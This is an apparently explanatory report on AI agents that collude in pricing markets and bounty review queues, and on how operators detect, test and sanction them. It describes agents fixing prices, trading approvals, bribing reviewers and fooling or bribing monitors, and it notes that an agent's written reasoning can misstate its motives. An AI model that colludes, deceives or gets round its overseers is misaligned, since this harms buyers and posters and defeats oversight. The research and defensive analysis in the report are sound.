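Sellers who could message each other coordinated more, according to an AI judge that read their reasoning but not their messages. They also asked for more than $90, and their asking prices grew more alike. The effect on buyers is less clear, because the price intervals with and without messages overlap. Sellers who could message each other also earned less in total ($451 against $613, again with overlapping intervals), presumably because they made fewer trades. So evidence of coordination is a poor measure of the damage it does.

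GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude sellers, which compromised more readily with buyers. The average price in the mixed group fell between those of the two single-model groups. Both models date from 2025, so the prices are weak evidence about current agents.

The company's chief executive pressured the sellers with a message saying that management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades and would decommission agents that didn't maintain healthy margins. Prices rose by almost $6, and coordination scores were high from the start. But the message gave every seller a reason to keep prices high, so each may have held out for a higher price without coordinating. Agrawal and colleagues also raise this possibility.

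To oversee the sellers, another agent scored their messages every round. The sellers knew this and had been told they could lose their trading licenses. If the overseer gave the highest score for collusion, the researchers cut all sellers' messages to five characters for the rest of the session. Prices fell by about $4, but the experiment doesn't separate the warning's effect from the restriction's. When the sellers were under pressure to make a profit, oversight lowered the price by only 10 cents. An operator therefore can't rely on a warning to restrain agents whose owners push them to earn more.

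The AI judge scored the same 500 rounds ten times and was very consistent, with self-agreement of 0.948 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers didn't compare the scores with human judgments, so this consistency doesn't show that the scores were right. Operators should test a message monitor on conversations they have already classified, including honest haggling.

Agents also don't always do what they plan. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software work, and let some of them talk privately. An AI judge scored the messages for collusion, and the researchers separately measured how much worse the group did than it would have without collusion. Agents that planned to collude often chose harmless actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". An operator that finds a suspicious message should therefore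 check the verdict that followed before deciding how much harm the message did.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an operator might check that reasoning for a corrupt motive. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how well such reasoning matched behavior. They had nine models set prices for 300 rounds in simulated two-firm markets, and had eight of those models do the same in three-firm markets.

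They measured collusion by profit:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means competitive profits, 1 means monopoly profits, and a negative score means profits below the competitive level. Lee and Park then compared what the agents wrote with what they did, using two scores. One measures whether the influences an agent named, such as a rival's price, matched the patterns in the market data. The other measures the gap between how often an agent wrote cooperatively or competitively and how often it priced that way.

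| Model, in markets with two firms | Collusion score | Match between stated and actual influences (1 is perfect) | Gap between stated and actual stance (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Of the nine models, GPT-5 most accurately described what influenced its prices, yet it kept profits well above the competitive level. Mistral 7B earned slightly more than the competitive profit without using any cooperative language, so a search for such language would have found nothing. The researchers found no significant relationship between collusion and how accurately a model described these influences, but nine models are too few to rule out a relationship.

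Lee and Park write in their subtitle that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. This goes further than their experiment, because they didn't ask a monitor to read the reasoning and pick out the colluders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly, and they accept that a regulator could have recognized this from its reasoning alone. The results do show that an accurate account of a decision doesn't make the decision honest, so a reviewer's sensible explanation is not a reason to skip a re-check.

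Reading agents' reasoning can also raise false alarms. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open-weight models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so the researchers couldn't read it, and neither can an operator whose reviewers run on those models.

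### Forcing an agent to break ranks

Tran and Yu propose testing how agents respond when one of them undercuts the others. A price cartel lasts only if its members expect to lose by undercutting it. If nobody would punish undercutting, high prices may just be a habit or a misreading of the market. By the broader definition used here, agents can collude without punishing anyone, but knowing whether they punish undercutting helps an operator choose a remedy.

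In one test, researchers copy a running market, including the agents' histories, notes and future random draws. They make a seller in one copy cut its price for one period, then let both copies continue. For example, two sellers both charge 1.81, and the researchers lower one price by 10%, to 1.63. If the rival then also charges 1.63 in that copy but still charges 1.81 in the other, it has fully matched the cut.

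A seller that fully matches a rival's price cut scores 1. A seller that maximizes only its current-period profit will still partly follow a cut, scoring 0.29 to 0.44 in this market. A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that and the cut loses money for the seller that made it. To check that the method would catch punishment, the researchers also tested agents they had told to punish, and one group of these scored 1.72.

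A forced price cut distinguished two pairs of agents with similar prices and profits. Tran and Yu trained one version of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. When each version then played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Tran and Yu then forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10%. In the pair trained against the copying rival, its partner didn't react, so the cut paid off. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, its partner matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money.

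The second result is fragile. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair of agents that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Of the nine untrained setups in the pricing game, only the GPT-5.2 setup punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

The method also needs agents the researchers can copy. Two identical copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23% to 45% through OpenAI's service. The extra noise requires more trials but doesn't bias the results. The test is better suited to lasting arrangements between agents than to one-off bribes, because a one-off bribe doesn't need punishment to sustain it.

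### A similar test for reviewers

The pricing test suggests a way to find reviewers who trade approvals. This is an inference, and none of these studies tried it on reviewers. Suppose agents A and B approve all of each other's work. The operator copies both agents, with their memories, into two test markets. In one, A approves B's latest submission as usual. In the other, the operator replaces A's approval with a rejection. B then reviews the same worthless fix from A in both markets, to test whether B's verdict depends on A's.

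An honest reviewer should reject the fix either way, because A's verdict doesn't change the fix's quality. Suppose B approves it in 40 of 100 runs after A's approval and in 10 of 100 after A's rejection. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 41 if the runs are independent. That would be strong evidence that B's approval depended on A's. The operator should repeat the test with a good fix to see whether B retaliates by rejecting it.

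Some controls would make the result easier to interpret. In one, a stranger issues the rejection, to check whether any rejection makes B stricter. In another, B has no memory of A's verdict, so the effect should disappear. The operator should also run the test on an agent it has told to trade approvals. To investigate a suspected bribe, the operator can cancel the payment in one copy and see whether the verdict changes.

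The operator would need permission from the reviewers' owners to copy their agents, and could make that permission a condition of admission. If the owners refuse, the operator can watch what happens when an ordinary re-check overturns one of A's approvals of B's work. If B then becomes stricter with A but not with other workers, the operator has weaker evidence of the same kind, without forcing a wrongful rejection on anyone.

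### Patterns in verdicts

A long run of approvals is weak evidence of collusion in a queue where most work is good. If reviewers approve 91% of submissions, a reviewer has a 15% chance of approving 20 in a row from an average worker. Comparing reviewers who judged the same worker is more informative. Suppose other reviewers approve 60% of a worker's submissions, and one reviewer has approved all ten it saw. If the submissions were of similar quality, this had about a 0.6% chance of happening. But if the operator checks 1,000 such pairs, about six will look this suspicious by chance.

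Overturned verdicts are better evidence because they show that an approval was wrong. If 1.1% of an honest reviewer's approvals are bad and the operator re-checks 50 of that reviewer's approvals, there is about a 1.8% chance that at least three will be overturned. Requiring five would flag only about one honest reviewer in 5,000 and would catch about two-thirds of reviewers who sell a tenth of their approvals. But if the operator re-checks 10% of approvals, a reviewer has to make about 500 approvals before 50 have been re-checked.

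Patterns in who reviews whom are a less reliable sign of collusion. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied computer science conferences where human reviewers can ask for the papers they want to review. The researchers added invented collusion rings to two sets of these requests, then tried to find the rings using only the requests and the papers' authorship.

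When ten colluders asked to review all of one another's papers, the best detector's list overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of names on both lists divided by the number of distinct names across the two. At that overlap, a detector that named ten people would have found four or five of the colluders. Honest groups who ask to review one another's papers can also look like a ring, and Jecmen and colleagues warn that a false accusation could damage a reviewer's reputation.

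*What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) suggests analyzing the text of reviews and other data alongside the requests. A bounty queue can also analyze payments and re-checks. Random assignment prevents reviewers from choosing whom to review.

### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector will mostly flag honest reviews if bribes are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 reviews involve a bribe, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 of the 100 bribed reviews and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags are right, or about 15%.

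In general, if a share *b* of reviews is bribed, and the detector flags a share *t* of the bribed reviews and *f* of the honest ones, the share of flags that are right is

*bt* ÷ [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

At least half the flags would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about 0.9% of honest reviews. An operator also won't know *b*, the share of reviews that involve bribes, in advance. If it is only 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the flags are right.

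A flag should therefore trigger a re-check rather than a penalty. If every flag cost the reviewer its $100 deposit, honest reviewers would lose $49,500 over these 10,000 reviews, or $5 per honest review, which is half the $10 fee. Re-checking all 585 flagged reviews at $10 each costs $5,850. If every bribe bought approval for bad work and re-checks never miss a fault, the operator finds all 90 flagged bribes. The same number of random re-checks would find about six.

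A re-check also clears most honest reviewers. If 1% of honest verdicts are wrong, and the detector is no more likely to flag those than correct ones, re-checks overturn about five of the 495 flagged honest verdicts. About 95% of the overturned verdicts then involve a bribe, compared with 15% of all flagged verdicts. The other 5% are honest mistakes, so an overturned verdict doesn't prove bribery.

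Re-checking only the reviews that two detectors both flag can reduce the number of re-checks. If both detectors have the error rates above and their errors are independent, they jointly flag 81 bribed reviews and about 25 honest ones, so 77% of the joint flags are correct. But requiring both flags means missing 19 bribes instead of 10, and two detectors that both react to large payments will often make the same mistakes. The operator also needs to keep re-checking some unflagged reviews at random to learn how many bribes its detectors miss.

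### Privacy, payments elsewhere and corrupt monitors

Monitoring also reduces honest participants' privacy. Messages about a software fix may contain unpublished code or customer data, and payment records can reveal a firm's suppliers. An operator can limit the intrusion by reading only the messages between a worker and the reviewer of its current job, and searching more widely only after a re-check overturns a verdict. Mao and colleagues mention proposals for agent payments that keep settlement details private. These would protect firms from rivals but leave the operator with less evidence. As a possible compromise, reviewers could privately tell the operator about any payments they receive from workers.

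The market's own payment records won't show a bribe paid by bank transfer or in computing time, but the verdict the bribe buys still has to appear in the queue, where the operator can re-check it. An operator with a limited budget should therefore fund re-checks before elaborate payment tracing. Re-checks can't reveal a bribe paid to get good work approved, but the poster still gets the work it paid for.

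Whoever runs the monitor can take bribes too. The worker and reviewer might pay up to $300 to have a flag dropped, as they would for a corrupt re-check. The operator can make this harder by automatically recording every flag in a log that the monitor can't edit, before any person or agent can dismiss the flag.

The operator can also test the monitor with planted bribes. A monitor that normally catches 90% of them has only about a 4% chance of missing five or more out of 20, so five misses would justify an investigation. The random re-checks should run separately from the monitor, so that bribing it can't stop them.

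## Responding when collusion is found

Suppose a re-check overturns the approval of a $200 software fix, and the payment records show that the worker sent the reviewer $30 the day before. The operator has to deal with the money, the two accounts, and every earlier verdict involving either account. The order matters because money that has left escrow usually can't be recovered, and an owner can delete an agent's memory in seconds.

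### From the first hold to the repair

The operator should first freeze both deposits and the $200, if it is still in escrow, and stop giving the two accounts new work. The freeze needs a time limit, since an honest worker has already spent $80 on the job. It also has to end before the job's deadline, because after that anyone can trigger a refund to the poster under ERC-8183, which would decide the case in the poster's favor even if the investigation isn't finished.

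Next, the operator copies the records: the submitted files, the evidence the reviewer received, the messages, the payments, and the model and instructions each agent was using. It should also ask the owners for a copy of each agent's memory, which may show when the reviewer stopped checking. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging agents' messages, actions, and memory operations from the start.

The operator then re-checks other verdicts involving the same parties. The most suspicious are the reviewer's other approvals of this worker, followed by approvals the worker got from other reviewers. The operator also re-checks a random sample of the reviewer's remaining approvals to estimate how many of those were also sold. If the reviewer sold 5% of them, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and costs $590 to re-check at $10 each. The operator should sample the reviewer's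 rejections too, since a rival may have paid for some of them. If any work fails the re-check, the operator should warn posters who are already using it.

The operator has enough evidence to put to the accused only at this point. Each owner should see the overturned verdict, the payment and any message that links them, and have a few days to answer. The $30 may have been for a dataset, or the reviewer may have made an honest mistake. Someone other than the person who raised the suspicion should decide the case. A wrong verdict proves a bad review, but a finding of bribery also requires evidence that the payment was for the verdict.

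The penalty should depend on what the operator can prove. The operator can take the deposit, recover the bounty and restrict the account, applying any reduction it has promised to those who report collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe three levels of exclusion. In a bounty queue, these could mean limiting a reviewer to small bounties with extra re-checks for a while, suspending it for a month, or banning it permanently.

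The last step is to fix whatever encouraged the collusion. An operator could easily skip this step, because removing the guilty account seems to solve the problem.

### What happens after an account is removed

Cahyono tested what ends existing collusion, using the earlier mutual-review game, in which the required log was too long to send but the points favored accepting work without it. After a pair had jointly accepted work without the log for the second time, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued copies of it under different conditions for three to five more episodes. Every condition started from the same histories, 15 from each of the three models, so differences between conditions don't come from how a particular pair began to collude.

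The table shows how often both agents then accepted without the log.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
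| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continued | 12% | 79% | 16% |

When one agent was replaced after the reward stopped, the agent that stayed still accepted without the log in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table's columns. The table counts only joint acceptances, which fell to zero because the newcomer never accepted without the log. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference. In a bounty queue, one reviewer's approval is enough to release the money, so an operator that removes one colluder may leave the other approving work it hasn't checked.

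While the reward continued, the remaining agent also made it easier for collusion to return. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one remaining agent jointly accepted at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, whether or not one of the agents had done so before. Collusion also returned in 69 of the 90 runs in which the replacement was a different model.

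The penalty was small enough that agents still gained by colluding, so the results are less discouraging than they look. Each correct verdict earned both agents 10 points. If both pieces of work were good, two acceptances earned each agent 20 points, or 10 after the penalty, while two rejections earned nothing. Naming the breach had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna than the lost points alone, which suggests that a penalty notice should identify the verdict and the rule it broke. Naming the breach had far less effect on the other two models.

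Memory affected collusion more than the current reward did. In this experiment, replacing an agent meant wiping its memory. Once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history. Deleting only part of the memory did not reliably end it. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding, but Gemini pairs still colluded in 45% of episodes and DeepSeek pairs in all of them. Deleting the agents' private notes had little effect on any model.

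An operator should therefore copy the agent's memory as evidence and then ask for a full reset. A reset is hard to verify when the owner runs the agent, so the operator should re-check the agent's verdicts closely afterwards. Limiting how far back an agent remembers might also help. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded in 6 of the first 25 episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next 25.

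Cahyono also fixed the cause of the collusion by letting the agents send complete logs. The colluders then rejected nearly all of the planted faulty work, about as reliably as agents with no memory, and nobody had to catch or punish them first. An operator that makes this kind of fix still has to check that reviewers reject work when the log doesn't arrive.

These percentages may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. The main tests also used only one kind of task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs did database searches instead, telling them that the reward had stopped cut joint acceptance to 1 episode in 25. None of the agents took money. Resetting a reviewer's memory might end its habit of colluding, but it won't stop a worker from making the same $30 offer again.

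### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with enforced penalties in a simulated market. Each round, two firms run by language models each chose how much of two products to make. The price of each product fell as the firms' combined output of it rose, an arrangement economists call Cournot competition. The firms could collude by splitting the products, with each making mainly one and holding a near-monopoly on it.

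The researchers measured this using concentration and specialization. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 0.82 for a split of 90 to 10. Specialization is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Competing firms may specialize somewhat if their costs differ, so the researchers compared both measures with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. They then scored each run for collusion from 0 to 4. For example, specialization more than 2.5 times the equilibrium level counted as severe and scored 4.

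In one version of the market, the firms had no rule against collusion. In another, their instructions prohibited collusion and market division and warned that somebody might be monitoring them. In the third, one program compared their output with fixed limits, and another applied penalties from a public list of permitted steps, called a governance graph. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for a round, with a minimum of $200. It could also be suspended. Two rounds of better conduct earned a credit that reduced the fine. The software logged every step, and each firm saw the other's status.

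The team tested three models and the three possible pairs of them, with 90 runs of each version.

| Measure | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialization above equilibrium, for the more specialized firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |
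| Combined profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban barely changed the averages, and with GPT-5 Mini the collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score in all six combinations of models, but it mostly corrected collusion after it had begun. The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. They also blocked 244 suspension requests because the suspected coordination hadn't lasted long enough.

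The fines may not explain all of the improvement. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice every round that listed what the program was monitoring and advised them to diversify, while the written ban stayed the same throughout. No group got the detailed notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The monitoring program and the final score also used the same measures, so a firm could improve its score just by spreading its output. Profits fell, which suggests that competition did increase, but the fines account for some of that drop.

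### Applying the sanctions to reviewers

The calculation behind the fines applies to reviews. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues require the chance of a penalty times its size to at least equal the gain from colluding, as in the earlier calculation of bribes. Publishing the penalties in advance and logging every step also make sense in a bounty queue, because they let reviewers check that the operator treats them alike.

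Collusion is much harder to detect in a bounty queue than in a Cournot market, where everyone can see output and a program can calculate concentration from it. A false approval looks like an honest one until somebody examines the work, so the same penalties would deter less in a queue with few re-checks.

A warning is a suitable first penalty for careless reviews but too lenient for proven bribes. If the operator re-checks 10% of approvals, a corrupt reviewer that charges $30 for each will have sold ten on average, and collected $300, by the time a re-check exposes one. A fine based on official income would also be too small, because 35% of a $10 fee is $3.50. Once the operator has proved a bribe, it should skip the warning and base the penalty on the bounty at stake.

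Suspensions can also cause harm. In a market with two firms, suspending one leaves the other with a monopoly. In a pool of 20 reviewers, an attacker that owns four accounts has a 20% chance of getting a given job. If it gets four honest reviewers suspended through false accusations, its chance rises to 25%. This is another reason to hear the accused before imposing anything more than a short hold.

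### Deciding whom to penalize

It can be hard to tell which agent caused the collusion. Idowu and colleagues note that investigators of a human cartel can trace decisions to particular people, while joint behavior among AI agents may come from their training or from the way they interact. In a review market, the operator can avoid part of this problem because every verdict has a signer. If two reviewers approved junk without checking it, each can lose a deposit for its own verdict, and nobody has to prove which one started the collusion.

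The right repair still depends on the cause, which could be the model, the owner's instructions, the agent's memory or the operator's own fees. The operator can investigate as Cahyono did, by running copies of the agent and changing one of these at a time. If even new agents with ordinary instructions learn to approve unchecked work, the fault is probably in the market's rules, and taking reviewers' deposits would punish them for the operator's mistake.

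A penalty also works only if the penalized agent can still be identified later. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who replaces a penalized "Model A" with "Model A.1", which differs in 1% of its parameters. There is no accepted test for when a changed agent becomes a new one. Conversely, an owner can put a different model behind an account with a good record. A copy that starts with the old agent's memory may also keep that agent's habits.

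It therefore makes more sense to penalize the owner than the software. Human law offers a precedent. Idowu and colleagues cite an Australian cartel case in which a court fined two waste companies and banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years, so the executives couldn't start again under a new company name. A market operator can ban owners in the same way only if it has verified who they are. It also has to be careful with platforms that register agents for thousands of customers, since penalizing the whole platform would hurt many customers who did nothing wrong.

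Operators also have to distinguish harmful cooperation from useful cooperation. Reviewers help posters when they warn each other about a new way of hiding backdoors, but not when they agree on a verdict before looking at the work. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalizing all coordination would discourage the useful kind, and that agents with similar training can act alike without coordinating at all. They know of no general way to make the distinction. An operator can at least write rules for what reviewers may discuss. For example, the rules could let two reviewers discuss methods at any time, but a particular submission only after both verdicts are final. A person will still have to judge cases the rules don't cover.

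### Who answers under bribery law

Courts punish people and companies, and an AI agent is neither. Whether anyone is liable for an agent's bribe depends on the country, and the UK's *Bribery Act 2010* shows why liability can be hard to establish.

A person commits an offence under the Act by offering, promising or giving an advantage to get somebody to perform a "relevant function" improperly, or to reward them for doing so. The offer alone is enough. Relevant functions include business activities that a reasonable person in the UK would expect someone to perform impartially or in good faith. Paid reviewing would probably qualify. An individual can get up to ten years in prison.

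The easiest case is an owner who tells an agent to bribe a reviewer. The owner has the required intent, and the Act covers offers made through a third party as well as direct ones. The case is much less clear if the owner only told the agent to earn as many bounties as possible and the agent came up with the $30 offer itself, because the owner may not have intended a bribe.

A company can also commit a further offence without intending anything itself. It is liable if a person "associated" with it bribes someone to win business or a business advantage for it, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf. A worker's agent does this, but the offence also requires that the associated person would be guilty of bribery. Software isn't a legal person, and the text of the Act leaves it unclear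 whether a court would find that software had the necessary intent.

This company offence covers paying bribes but not taking them, so it wouldn't apply to the reviewer's owner. Accepting a bribe is a separate offence, and in some circumstances a recipient can commit it without knowing that the conduct was improper. An owner who notices unexplained payments from workers and lets the agent carry on therefore takes a legal risk, although a court would still have to decide whether the agent's acts count as the owner's.

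The Act also creates risks for people with better motives. A worker who pays $75 because a reviewer threatens to reject good work could be committing an offence, even without trying to buy a wrong verdict, because the Act also prohibits giving someone an advantage knowing that accepting it is itself improper. An operator that plants bribe offers as a test should get legal advice for the same reason. The owners' advance agreement might help, but the Act's specific defence for necessary conduct covers only the intelligence services and the armed forces.

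### Who answers under competition law

Competition law might cover workers who jointly refuse a task until its reward rises, though a bribery statute doesn't. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between undertakings (broadly, businesses) that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Because an anticompetitive effect can be enough, the authorities don't always have to show that anyone meant to harm competition, but they do have to show some form of coordination between separate businesses. If a single owner runs all the refusing accounts, there is no separate business to coordinate with, so the case is more likely to be fraud.

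The rule attributes an agent's acts to its owner more readily than the bribery statute does. Dechert's *New EU Guidelines* explains how the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty*, which cover cooperation between competitors, apply to algorithms. If a company uses an algorithm to set its prices or strategy, the guidelines treat it as having "direction or control" over that algorithm. The company is then responsible for what it does through the algorithm, just as it is for its staff. The guidelines set out the Commission's view and don't bind the EU's courts.

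Even if the agents' conduct can be attributed to someone, it must also amount to an agreement or a concerted practice. If the agents of five workers exchange messages and promise to hold out for $161, that looks like an ordinary cartel, but it may not be illegal if each agent has separately learned that waiting earns more. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) considered it quite uncertain whether coordination that pricing tools develop themselves could count as an unlawful agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a legal paper on Article 101, likewise treats algorithms under human control separately from those that act autonomously.

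Staying silent about a proposal to collude can also be risky. Chambers describes a Lithuanian case in which travel agencies had received a message through a platform they all used. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume the agencies knew what the message said because it had been sent to them, as long as they had a chance to show otherwise. Knowing about the message was not enough by itself to prove collusion. If a worker's agent receives a proposal to hold out for a higher reward, its owner may never see it, and it is unclear whether a court would presume that the owner knew. An owner would be safer if the agent openly rejected such proposals and reported them.

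An operator can enforce its own rules before courts settle these questions. Its contract can make each owner responsible for whatever the owner's agent does in the market, including offers nobody told it to make. The operator then only has to prove that the agent broke a rule, not what anyone intended. National law may still limit the size of the penalty, and a contract can't protect an owner from prosecution.
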